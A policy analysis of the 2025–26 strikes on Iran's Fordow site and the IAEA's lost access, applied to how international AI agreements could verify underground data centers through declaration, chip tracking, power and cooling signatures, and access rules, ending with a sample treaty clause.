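On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after Grossi had attended indirect American–Iranian talks in Geneva. The IAEA stopped inspections for a second time. In June it reported damage done that spring at Natanz, near the Bushehr power station and at a heavy-water plant, but none at Fordow. By then inspectors had returned only to Bushehr.

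The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June, which Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) reproduces. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was until the two sides reached a final deal. They would agree on a method for dealing with the enriched uranium, and at a minimum Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment for later talks, which were to finish within 60 days unless both sides agreed to continue.

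The memorandum did not require Iran to reopen Fordow or any other bombed site. It also gave the IAEA no role in checking the freeze, which is hard to do without inspectors. Inspectors would eventually have gone to the uranium for the promised dilution, but only after the two governments had agreed how to dilute it.

Officials soon disagreed about whether inspections would resume. Davenport (2026) reported in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Vice President Vance expected discussions on inspections within days, and that Grossi promised inspections would "indeed take place". On the day Grossi spoke, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out any access to the bombed facilities before a final agreement.

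The ceasefire broke down within two weeks of the signing, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships and retaliated. According to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026), American forces struck Iran again on 7 and 8 July, and Trump said on 8 July that the memorandum "is over". Another 13 nights of strikes began on 11 July.

The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) reported that the planned peace talks never took place, but Davenport described two rounds of meetings, in Switzerland and Qatar. Both accounts may be right, because those meetings were about carrying out the memorandum, and talks on the final deal were to follow only after the first steps had begun.

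In September Iran was still rejecting routine inspections. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reported that Iran called the demand for them "irrational" while attacks continued. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council that month. In November Grossi told the Board that his inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

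The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle now prevented inspectors from entering the bombed sites. Contamination would be a hazard, since uranium gas forms toxic compounds when it reacts with water, but Grossi had said of Natanz in June 2025 that people could manage the risk with respirators and other protection. The risk of further attack is a more serious problem, which inspectors cannot solve.

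At the end of November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, again rejected the IAEA's inspection demands, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). As of early December 2026, inspectors have not returned to Fordow.

### The unverified uranium

The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, its most highly enriched stock, on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' past operating records.

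If the whole stock is enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven of the agency's "significant quantities". Holdren assumes that one bomb needs about 39 kg of 60% uranium as starting material, so by his estimate the stock would be enough for eleven bombs. Iran could in principle use the 60% uranium directly in a weapon, but Davenport noted that the device would be large and unwieldy.

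Nobody outside Iran knows how much of the uranium stock remains or where all of it is. Before the war Iran stored most of it in the tunnels at Isfahan, and Grossi believed in March 2026 that a significant part was still there. Iran claimed in June 2025 that it had moved nuclear material out of Fordow and Natanz before the American raid. Grossi reminded Araghchi that Iran must declare any such move to the agency, but it has never done so. Some of the uranium may be under rubble.

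The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It has gone nearly eighteen months without checking the stock, and it reports that it has lost continuity of knowledge. If inspectors return, they would have to measure what Iran shows them, compare it with the estimate for June 2025, and decide whether bomb damage could explain any shortfall. Iran might say that missing uranium was lost in the attack, and the agency could find that hard to disprove.

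Diluting the uranium would reduce the danger considerably. To bring 440.9 kg from 60% down to 5%, Iran would mix it with about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium. Andrea Stricker, one of the analysts who studied the Fordow archive, objected in Fortune (2026) that Iran could reverse this, and that exporting or destroying the material would be better. She is right that Iran could reverse it, but doing so would take time. On Holdren's figures, making one bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium takes about eleven times as much work from 5% material as from 60%. One cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges would need about 17 months instead of six weeks.

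### What depth bought

Depth gave Fordow some protection. Israel hit Natanz on the first day of the war, but Fordow remained undamaged until the United States joined nine days later. Only the United States had a weapon that could plausibly reach the halls, so Israel could not destroy the plant on its own. This may also have helped prevent an earlier attack, though Israel had other reasons to hold back, including American opposition and the 2015 nuclear deal.

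Depth seems to have protected the Isfahan tunnels better than it protected Fordow. CNN reported that Caine told senators the United States had not used its largest bombs at Isfahan because the tunnels were too deep for them to work. If so, depth protected much of the enriched uranium but not the plant that had made most of it. The contents also matter, because a cylinder of uranium can sit in a sealed tunnel without electricity or ventilation, whereas a hall of centrifuges needs both to operate.

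The raid is therefore a mixed result for a government deciding whether to build underground. Iran had described Fordow as a plant that would keep enriching uranium if someone bombed Natanz. Fordow survived the first nine days of the strikes but could not serve that purpose once the United States attacked. The mountain made the attack slower and more difficult, and left other states less certain about what the attack had destroyed.

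### What declaration bought

Fordow's status as a declared site did not protect it from attack in June 2025. The agency assessed that the attacks had affected an unfinished reactor and seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, including all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Another 13 declared facilities were not damaged. Most were research reactors, laboratories and power stations, so the attackers seem to have chosen targets based on how they could contribute to a bomb rather than on their legal status.

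Declaring Fordow did not necessarily cause the attack. The United States had found the plant before Iran declared it, and would probably have hesitated even less to bomb a secret enrichment plant. Inspections may also have delayed the attack, because for years they gave other governments evidence that Iran was not making weapon-grade uranium there. But a state that expects inspections to keep protecting its site must now explain why they stopped protecting Fordow, where inspectors were working twelve days before the bombing.

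### The incentive to declare

A state that cares only about avoiding attack would compare two risks. Declaring a plant is the safer choice if

chance of attack if declared < chance of discovery if secret × chance of attack once discovered

The 2025 strikes raised the apparent risk of attack on declared plants, which makes secrecy more attractive. As an invented example, suppose a state sees a 50% chance of keeping a plant hidden and an 80% chance that an enemy would attack the plant after finding it. Secrecy then carries a 40% risk of attack, and declaring the plant is safer only if it brings the risk below 40%. The strikes strengthen the case for secrecy most for small sites, which satellites and spies are likely to miss. They matter less for a large project such as Fordow, because foreign governments will probably find it anyway.

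Iran has become less open since the strikes. It has withheld IFEP's location, and the construction CSIS tracked at Pickaxe Mountain reached a new peak in 2026. This is only weak evidence that Iran is moving away from sites the agency knows well, because Iran began the Pickaxe tunnels about five years before the strikes.

Secrecy has several disadvantages that the comparison above leaves out. Iran's refusal to account for its uranium contributed to the return of sanctions and to its referral to the Security Council. It also left Iran without independent evidence to counter Trump's claim in February 2026 that it was rebuilding its programme, a claim he then used to justify war. However, Iran had by then reopened all but one of its undamaged facilities to inspectors, and this did not prevent the attack.

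States can strengthen the incentive to declare a site by promising not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Each gives the other a list of its sites every January, and the promise covers the sites on the list. The agreement has survived several military crises, but both countries can also retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iran has no such deterrent, and the non-attack pledge in its June 2026 memorandum with the United States lasted less than two weeks.

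## What can a buried data center hide, and why would anyone build one?

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, Iranian drones hit commercial data centers in the Gulf. Data center owners now have the same reason to build underground that Iran gave for Fordow, which is protection from attack. Rock would hide the building and some of the equipment around it. But a large AI data center needs hundreds of times as much electricity as Fordow probably used and turns nearly all of it into heat, so other governments would probably still find it. They would struggle to find a small data center, buried or not.

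Several proposed international agreements would limit or monitor the training of advanced AI systems. Developers train these systems by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, usually thousands of them linked together. Verifiers can't check what the chips are doing without knowing where the chips are, so any such agreement would depend on locating "compute", meaning the chips and the data centers that hold them.

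### How far chips resemble uranium

Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are very hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A state would therefore find it very hard to build a secret factory for such chips today. Chips and centrifuges also both have civilian and dangerous uses. A cluster of chips can run a bank's customer service chatbot or train a forbidden model, much as a cascade of centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

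Chips are much easier to move than a centrifuge plant, which is full of delicate machines and pipework. Workers can unplug a server, drive it to another building and soon have it running again.

Computation also leaves no particles for inspectors to swab. Verifiers would have to monitor the chips while they run or check the owner's records afterwards. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest rerunning part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust and checking whether the results match.

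A trained model is also harder to account for than uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a model is a file that its owner can copy without using anything up.

The enrichment work needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, at about 5,000 SWU on Holdren's figures, but the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find more efficient methods. An agreement on data centers would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller facilities over time, which are the hardest to detect.

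### The attacks in the Gulf

According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iranian Shahed drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) before sunrise on 1 March, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS, the world's largest cloud computing provider, reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting in a statement published by Fortune (2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

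RUSI thought Iran had very probably targeted the UAE sites deliberately, and described the attack as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Iranian media claimed the aim was to find out how the centers supported enemy military operations. The American military uses AWS, but RUSI doubted that Iran knew whether any military work ran in those buildings. It suggested that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest.

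On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of other facilities in the region as targets, including data centers owned by Microsoft and Google, according to The Intercept. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a huge AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site's supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, confirmed through two unnamed sources that the site was near an air base that hosts American troops. The location had not been public, so keeping it secret had given the project little protection.

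Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reported that, six months after the attack, AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain or one in the UAE, and was still working on two others in the UAE. Most customers of the UAE sites had recovered by using copies of their data. In Bahrain, AWS had run out of ways to restore anything that customers had not already moved elsewhere.

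The law of war may not protect data centers from attack. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that under the dominant legal view, a whole data center can become a military objective once it contributes effectively to military action. An attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians, but cloud companies often cannot tell exactly what their machines support, and outsiders know even less. So a company that rents computing power to both banks and armies has good reason to worry about air attack.

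### Reasons to dig, and the cost

The UAE is considering building some of its AI data centers underground. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned campus that would use 5 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. Sources told Reuters that the later phases would probably be spread across the country, and that officials might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was going as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

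These plans look like ordinary precautions. Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reported that the country was also considering putting parts of Dubai's planned new airport underground. The UAE announced the AI campus in 2025, and American companies are helping to build it, so burying parts of it would not make the project secret. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that the strikes had not ended the Gulf's AI ambitions.

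Some owners put data centers underground long before the war, in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. In Stockholm, the internet company Bahnhof runs one in a former civil defence shelter. In Norway, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies an old mineral mine and uses cold fjord water for cooling. Owners may choose such places because the space already exists, the cooling is cheap, or the rock protects against storms and intruders as well as bombs. They often advertise the location to customers.

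New underground construction is expensive. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) cites Larry Hall, who sells bunker space in Kansas, as saying that a hardened underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. He estimated that it would take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. Hall has a commercial interest in bunkers, and a tunnel inside a mountain might cost more or less.

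Hall's price is still small beside the cost of AI chips. A facility for 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 2,000 square metres, according to a figure cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, so 100,000 would need about 215,000 square feet. Burying them would add roughly $215 million at Hall's price. Stargate UAE is expected to cost $30 billion for 1 GW. At that rate, a data center using 150 megawatts (MW) would cost about $4.5 billion. Burial would add about 5%, plus the extra cost of more complicated cooling and power supplies. A government worried about air strikes might pay that readily, though the delay could be harder to accept.

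Most companies have cheaper ways to protect their data. Jones found that few were building underground, and the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told her that the cheapest way was to keep copies in several regions. But copies of data do not replace destroyed chips, so a government that wanted to keep training AI systems through a war would need to protect the chips or have others available.

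### What rock hides

Analysts can often recognise a large data center in a satellite image by its cooling equipment, such as chillers and cooling towers, which seems too large for the building beside it. If the data center is underground, they have no building to compare with the equipment, and the owner can put some of the equipment in tunnels. Satellites would also miss most of the activity they could see between buildings at a surface site.

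But the owner would first have to dig out a large space. One hall in the Fordow drawings covers 3,250 square metres, and a data center with 100,000 H100s would need about six halls of that size, plus room for cooling and electrical equipment. Satellite images showed the digging at both Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain. An owner who reused an old mine would have less to dig, so verifiers would also need to know where the large existing mines and bunkers are.

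Western governments found at Fordow that seeing a tunnel is not enough to tell what it is for. They would probably find a large buried data center easier to identify, because they could look for a power supply and cooling system of the right size.

Other signs come from people and paperwork. With eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, all of which would have to arrive by road or rail. Some of the engineers who installed them or the staff who kept them running might talk, as Alireza Akbari is said to have done about Fordow. Suppliers and power companies would also keep records, although outsiders could not always see them.

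None of these signs would show what the chips were computing, but the roof of a surface data center hides that just as well.

### Power and heat

Electricity use is the clearest difference between a large data center and an enrichment plant. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 70 MW for the chips alone, and close to 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rougher figure of 10 MW per 10,000 chips, which gives 100 MW for 100,000. The higher estimate is about what 125,000 American homes use.

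Fordow needed far less power. Commercial centrifuge plants use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, Fordow's capacity of about 8,300 SWU a year in May 2025 would have required an average of 47 kilowatts. Iran's machines were less efficient, and the tunnels needed lighting and ventilation, but even ten times that power would be less than half a megawatt, about what a data center with a few hundred H100s uses. A 150 MW data center would use more than 300 times as much.

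Fordow's electricity supply was therefore unlikely to reveal the site. An underground data center with 100,000 H100s would need its own power station or a substantial grid connection, with high-voltage lines and a substation. Verifiers might see these from above, and could ask the local utility where the electricity was going.

The heat is just as hard to conceal. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the mountain or the chips will overheat. The rock could not absorb it for long, since 150 MW would warm about 600,000 cubic metres of rock by 10°C in a day. If the owner cooled the halls with outside air alone, and the air warmed by 15°C passing through, fans would have to move more than 8,000 cubic metres every second. Evaporating water instead would use over 5,000 tonnes a day. A river, lake or sea could carry the heat away less conspicuously, but the site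 would have to be near the water and have large pipes.

The cooling system also limits how much protection burial provides. The United States attacked Fordow through its ventilation shafts, and a large data center would need far bigger openings or pipes for cooling. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), said that destroying some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. The chips in a buried data center might survive such an attack but stay offline until engineers repaired the cooling.

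Many current projects are larger than this example. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW were due to start operating in 2026, and the full 1 GW would be enough to power about 670,000 to one million H100s. The whole campus would be five times as large. According to The Intercept, Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on 500,000 chips at an Amazon data center in Indiana. Those are Amazon's own chips, each less powerful than an H100. Burying a site on this scale would do very little to hide that it exists.

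### Smaller facilities

Smaller facilities are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten examined detection for facilities of different sizes, measured in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The table combines their findings with an estimate of how much training each facility could do in a year, assuming each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed.

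| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How distinctive it looks | Training operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large cooling plant | Hard to mistake for an ordinary building | About 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of its size | About 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket | About 10²⁵ |
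| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no distinctive exterior | About 10²⁴ |

The cooling equipment for 10,000 H100-equivalents still stands out. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd. The chillers for 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on many other buildings, and the equipment for 100 resembles the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

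Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide that use more than 10 MW. A verification agency could plausibly check all of them. There may be 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much.

The threshold of 10,000 is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on one test of software that tries to recognise data centers in satellite images. The software found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this weakness and note that intelligence agencies may have better methods. Their comparisons also assume a building on the surface. Burial removes the building, but a row of cooling towers outside a tunnel might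 look even stranger than one beside a small warehouse.

All these estimates are for owners who don't try to hide their facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state did try, verifiers could not fully rule out hidden facilities, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

How much burying a data center matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the proposals compared set a strict limit on the computation used to train a model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the table's assumptions, a facility would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the highest limit in ten months, and verifiers would have a good chance of finding one that large. A facility with only 100 H100s could reach the lowest limit in the same time. For the lower limits, verifiers could not rely on finding buildings from outside, whether the buildings were underground or on an ordinary street.

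### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so verifiers could record each chip there and follow it to its destination. Inspectors could then visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This method resembles the IAEA's use of inventories and seals to track uranium, and it would work the same way in a tunnel.

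Verifiers might also locate chips by sending them signals from several computers in known places and timing the replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away, and replies to several computers would narrow the area further. This would reveal roughly where a chip was, but not how deep it was or what it was doing, which might reassure a government afraid of air strikes. But current chips would need better protection against tampering before verifiers could trust the replies.

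Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced the ownership of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that verifiers could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centers covers only about three million of them, or 15%, though it deliberately leaves out smaller sites.

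A million chips could fill ten clusters of 100,000, but this is an upper limit on what someone might be hiding. Many of the missing chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has yet asked about their chips. The IAEA has a similar gap in its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges. To close the gap for chips, a new agreement would first have to require each state to declare the chips it already has, and verifiers would need sales records to check whether the declarations were complete.

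## Should declaration rather than depth decide when buried compute is concealment?

A government that declares a data center and lets inspectors work there is not hiding it, however deep it is. Declaration is therefore a better test of concealment than depth, but it has to lead to access, because a government can also declare a site and keep everyone out. Depth raises a separate problem because it makes a site harder to disable by force. States that want to keep the option of using force would do better to negotiate a limit on hardening than to call every deep site concealed.

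### What the proposals require

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for finding forbidden training runs and data centers. At a declared data center, inspectors would compare the chips' identification numbers with the owner's inventory, look for tampering and read the chips' activity logs. They might stay on site permanently. A state that suspected cheating elsewhere could call for a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

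Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, built their scheme around declaration. Verifiers would have to confirm that declared computing follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. The scheme has six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these checks, so burial would do little to weaken most of them as long as verifiers could get inside to install their equipment.

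Most of the equipment needed to verify rules on data centers does not exist yet. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think states could verify such rules within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would need special monitoring hardware in each data center, and one jointly checked data center to analyse the results without exposing anyone's secrets. Until then, Scher and Thiergart point out, states can often make up for missing technology by granting more physical access.

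The most detailed proposal is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, under a council initially made up of the United States and China. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. The table compares the draft's main duties with the nuclear rules.

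| Matter | Draft AI agreement | Closest nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Register of chips and their locations within 120 days, updated every 90 days | Initial report of nuclear material, then monthly changes |
| New site | At least 14 days' notice before chips move there, and approval of the move | Design information as soon as the state decides to build (modified Code 3.1) |
| Declared site | Continuous monitoring on site | Regular and unannounced inspections, with seals and cameras |
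| Suspect site | Access within 24 hours, if the council agrees | Access at 24 hours' notice, under the Additional Protocol |
| Measures to defeat satellites | Forbidden if they are deliberate concealment | No equivalent in Iran's safeguards agreement |

Two of these duties are weaker than they look. The council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Because the duty to declare a site depends on the chips in it, a government could also dig and fit out an empty hall without telling anyone. Fourteen days is much shorter than even the 180 days' notice under the original Code 3.1. Requiring approval for each move of chips partly makes up for this, since the verifiers could refuse until they had examined the new site.

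### Does any proposal restrict depth?

The draft treaty has no rule on depth or underground sites. Wasil and colleagues thought an agreement might restrict where states put data centers, and they listed burial as a way to evade satellites, but they did not propose a depth limit. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the policies in eight proposals, including all five described above. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations, but none of the categories concerns depth or underground siting.

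The draft treaty might still restrict burial by accident. It forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". National technical means are satellites and the other tools a state uses to watch from outside. Rock blocks a satellite's view whatever the builder intended, so a buried data center would break the rule only if the concealment was deliberate. Governments would again argue about motives, as they did over Fordow.

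Scher and colleagues took the phrase from Cold War arms control. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, contained the same ban but added that neither side had to change its current construction practices. Both countries kept missiles in hardened underground silos that the other could count from above, so they accepted hardening while forbidding concealment. The AI draft has no such exemption, and it needs one if its drafters mean to allow underground data centers.

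### The case for a declaration test

Under a declaration test, a data center is concealed if and only if it is undeclared, regardless of depth. No author discussed here defends so strict a rule. It is a hypothetical for analysis, based on the modified Code 3.1 and the draft treaty's duty to register chips.

The advantage of a declaration rule is that verifiers can compare a site they have found with a list of declared sites, without judging the government's motives. If the site should be on the list and is missing, the government has broken the rule, and nobody has to prove what the chips were computing. The rule works equally well for a tunnel and a rented warehouse, which matters because a small data center is hard to recognise on an ordinary street. It also leaves a government free to bury its declared data centers to protect them from drones or missiles.

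The test depends on the list being honest and useful. A government could satisfy a badly written rule by declaring "one facility in the central province". A list also doesn't help verifiers find sites missing from it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if verifiers cannot find hidden facilities, they monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

### The case for a depth test

A depth test would count burial against a state even if the state had declared the site. Supporters could argue that rock blocks the view from satellites, that a tunnel network can contain rooms missing from the plans, and that a deep site can survive an attempt to shut it down by force.

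In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from hacking and corrupt insiders to missile strikes on data centers. A data center that rivals could not disable would undermine this deterrence.

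Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that burial would succeed. They estimate that a large underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be exposed to hackers, insiders and sabotage during construction. But they worry that even rumours of such a project could frighten a rival into acting. They therefore recommend "formal understandings" against fortifying data centers, by analogy with the ABM Treaty, under which each superpower left itself open to the other's missiles.

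They object to fortification because it protects a project, not because it hides one. This report extends their argument by treating depth as concealment, to give the depth test its strongest form. The extension is weak because a government can openly announce a fortified site.

The argument about protection is better, but it depends on how long a forbidden training run takes. By the draft treaty's figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. No air force could respond in that time, whether the chips were in a mountain or a field, so an agreement with such a low limit has to rely on monitoring that stops a run as it begins. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about four months, which might give other states time to attack, and depth could then decide whether the attack worked. Destroying the data center after training is finished achieves much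 less, because the owner can keep copies of the model elsewhere.

Force is also only one way to stop a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could stop a project instead, and they mention "joint off-switches" that several states would control. The draft treaty would allow remote switches in the chips, which could turn off a buried data center as easily as one on the surface. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chip controls that can resist a capable state could take two to five years. A government at war might also see an off-switch controlled by its enemy as a weapon.

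The draft treaty can be criticized for letting a state put all its declared chips under a mountain. It calls for states to gather their chips in fewer places, partly to make them easier to disable. It also permits military strikes as a last resort and lists the 2025 raid on Fordow among its precedents.

Inspectors can walk through a tunnel network, but they cannot easily tell what lies behind a concrete wall. They could look for chips in a hidden room by metering the site's electricity, but no meter is exact. If they could measure a 100-megawatt (MW) site only to within 5%, the owner might conceal a 5 MW load, enough for about 5,000 H100s. By the draft's figures, those chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in little more than two days. The risk of hidden rooms is a good reason to inspect buried sites more thoroughly, though large surface sites present much the same problem.

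A flat ban on deep data centers would be hard to write and unfair to some states. Owners already run data centers in old mines and bunkers for reasons unrelated to any agreement. The same depth gives different protection in soft earth and hard rock. After the Iranian attacks of March 2026, a Gulf government would also have good reason to refuse a rule that kept its data centers exposed to drones.

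A narrower limit could meet some of these objections. States might allow roofs that stop drones but ban shelters designed to survive the largest bombs, or they might allow each state one or two deep sites. The ABM Treaty similarly limited each side to two defended areas, and later to one. Such a limit would directly address the worry about protection, and a state that broke it would be violating a rule against hardening rather than one against concealment.

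### The case for an access test

Under an access test, a site counts as open as long as verifiers can check it, and declaration is only the first step. This position is also an inference, based on the comparison of Iranian sites, where the IAEA's knowledge depended more on access than on depth or legal status, and on the importance of inspection in all five verification proposals.

Continuing access matters even more for chips than for centrifuges, because chips are easier to move and leave no residue for inspectors to swab. A monthly visit would show that the chips were present that day, but not what they had been doing since the last visit. The draft treaty therefore calls for continuous monitoring and requires owners to switch off chips if verifiers cannot tell what the chips are doing.

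The test has two weaknesses. It applies only to sites verifiers know about, so it cannot replace a duty to declare. It also treats every loss of access alike, although a government may shut inspectors out because it is cheating, because the roof has collapsed or because someone is bombing the site. A site that nobody can check is unverified, but calling it concealed implies that the government chose to hide it.

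### Five patterns from Iran

The table applies each test to five patterns, with the nearest Iranian example of each.

| Pattern | Iranian example | Declaration test | Depth test | Access test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared late | Fordow in 2009 | Concealed until declared | Suspect before and after | Concealed until inspectors enter |
| Declared without location or access | Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant (IFEP) | Not concealed | No answer, as the depth is unknown | Concealed |
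| Declared but used beyond its declaration | Fordow in January 2023 | Site not concealed | Suspect | Not concealed, if inspectors can find the misuse |
| Dug but not yet equipped | Pickaxe Mountain, if its halls are still empty | Depends on when the duty to declare begins | Suspect at once | Unknown until inspectors enter |
| Declared and then attacked | Fordow since June 2025 | Not concealed | Suspect, as some equipment may have survived | Concealed, whatever the reason for the closure |

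Depth is the worst of the tests for concealment. Fordow was just as deep when inspectors were counting its centrifuges as it was after they had left, so depth is nearly useless for deciding whether a state is hiding something, though it does identify sites that would be hard to destroy.

The declaration test fails on IFEP, which Iran declared without revealing its exact location. Requiring a precise location would fix part of the problem, but Iran could have given the coordinates and still refused to let inspectors in.

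The access test gives the right answer for IFEP but a harsh one for Fordow after the raid. In the first weeks, bomb damage and the danger of further attacks were enough to explain the inspectors' absence. More than a year later, with Iran refusing even to report on the plant, those reasons are less convincing.

Late declaration would do more harm with a data center than with an enrichment site if the chips had already been running. Iran wrote to the IAEA before it had installed any centrifuges at Fordow, and inspectors could later look for particles from secret enrichment. If a government declared a data center with 100,000 H100s two weeks after switching it on, it could already have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors might have only the owner's logs to rely on.

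An empty tunnel should be less alarming if verifiers are tracking chips well. Iran makes its own centrifuges, whereas only a few factories make advanced chips, so a government would struggle to fill a secret hall with new chips. But it might use chips that verifiers had already lost track of. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

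An attacked data center would also be easier to monitor from outside than an attacked enrichment plant. Unlike stored uranium, chips are harmless without power, so verifiers could learn a good deal by checking that no large power supply reached the site. They would still have to make sure that nobody removed the chips.

Misuse of a declared site would raise much the same problem as it did at Fordow. A company might declare that its chips were answering customers' questions and secretly use them to train a new model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical safeguard. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow the group only a very slow connection to the rest of the building, which would work equally well underground.

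### A sample clause

The following illustrative clause combines declaration with access and deals with depth separately. Its numbers are rough choices that negotiators would need to test.

1. **Reporting date.** A party shall declare any data center meant to hold chips equal to more than 1,000 H100s. It shall do so within 30 days of deciding to build the data center, authorising it or converting an existing space for it, whichever comes first.
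2. **Empty underground halls.** A party shall also declare any new underground space that has more than 2,000 square metres of floor and a planned power supply above 10 MW, whatever its purpose. Verifiers may visit to confirm what it is for.
3. **Location.** The declaration shall give the exact coordinates of the site and every entrance, together with a floor plan.
4. **Design check.** Verifiers may visit at any stage of construction. The party shall bring in no chips until verifiers have confirmed that the site matches its design.
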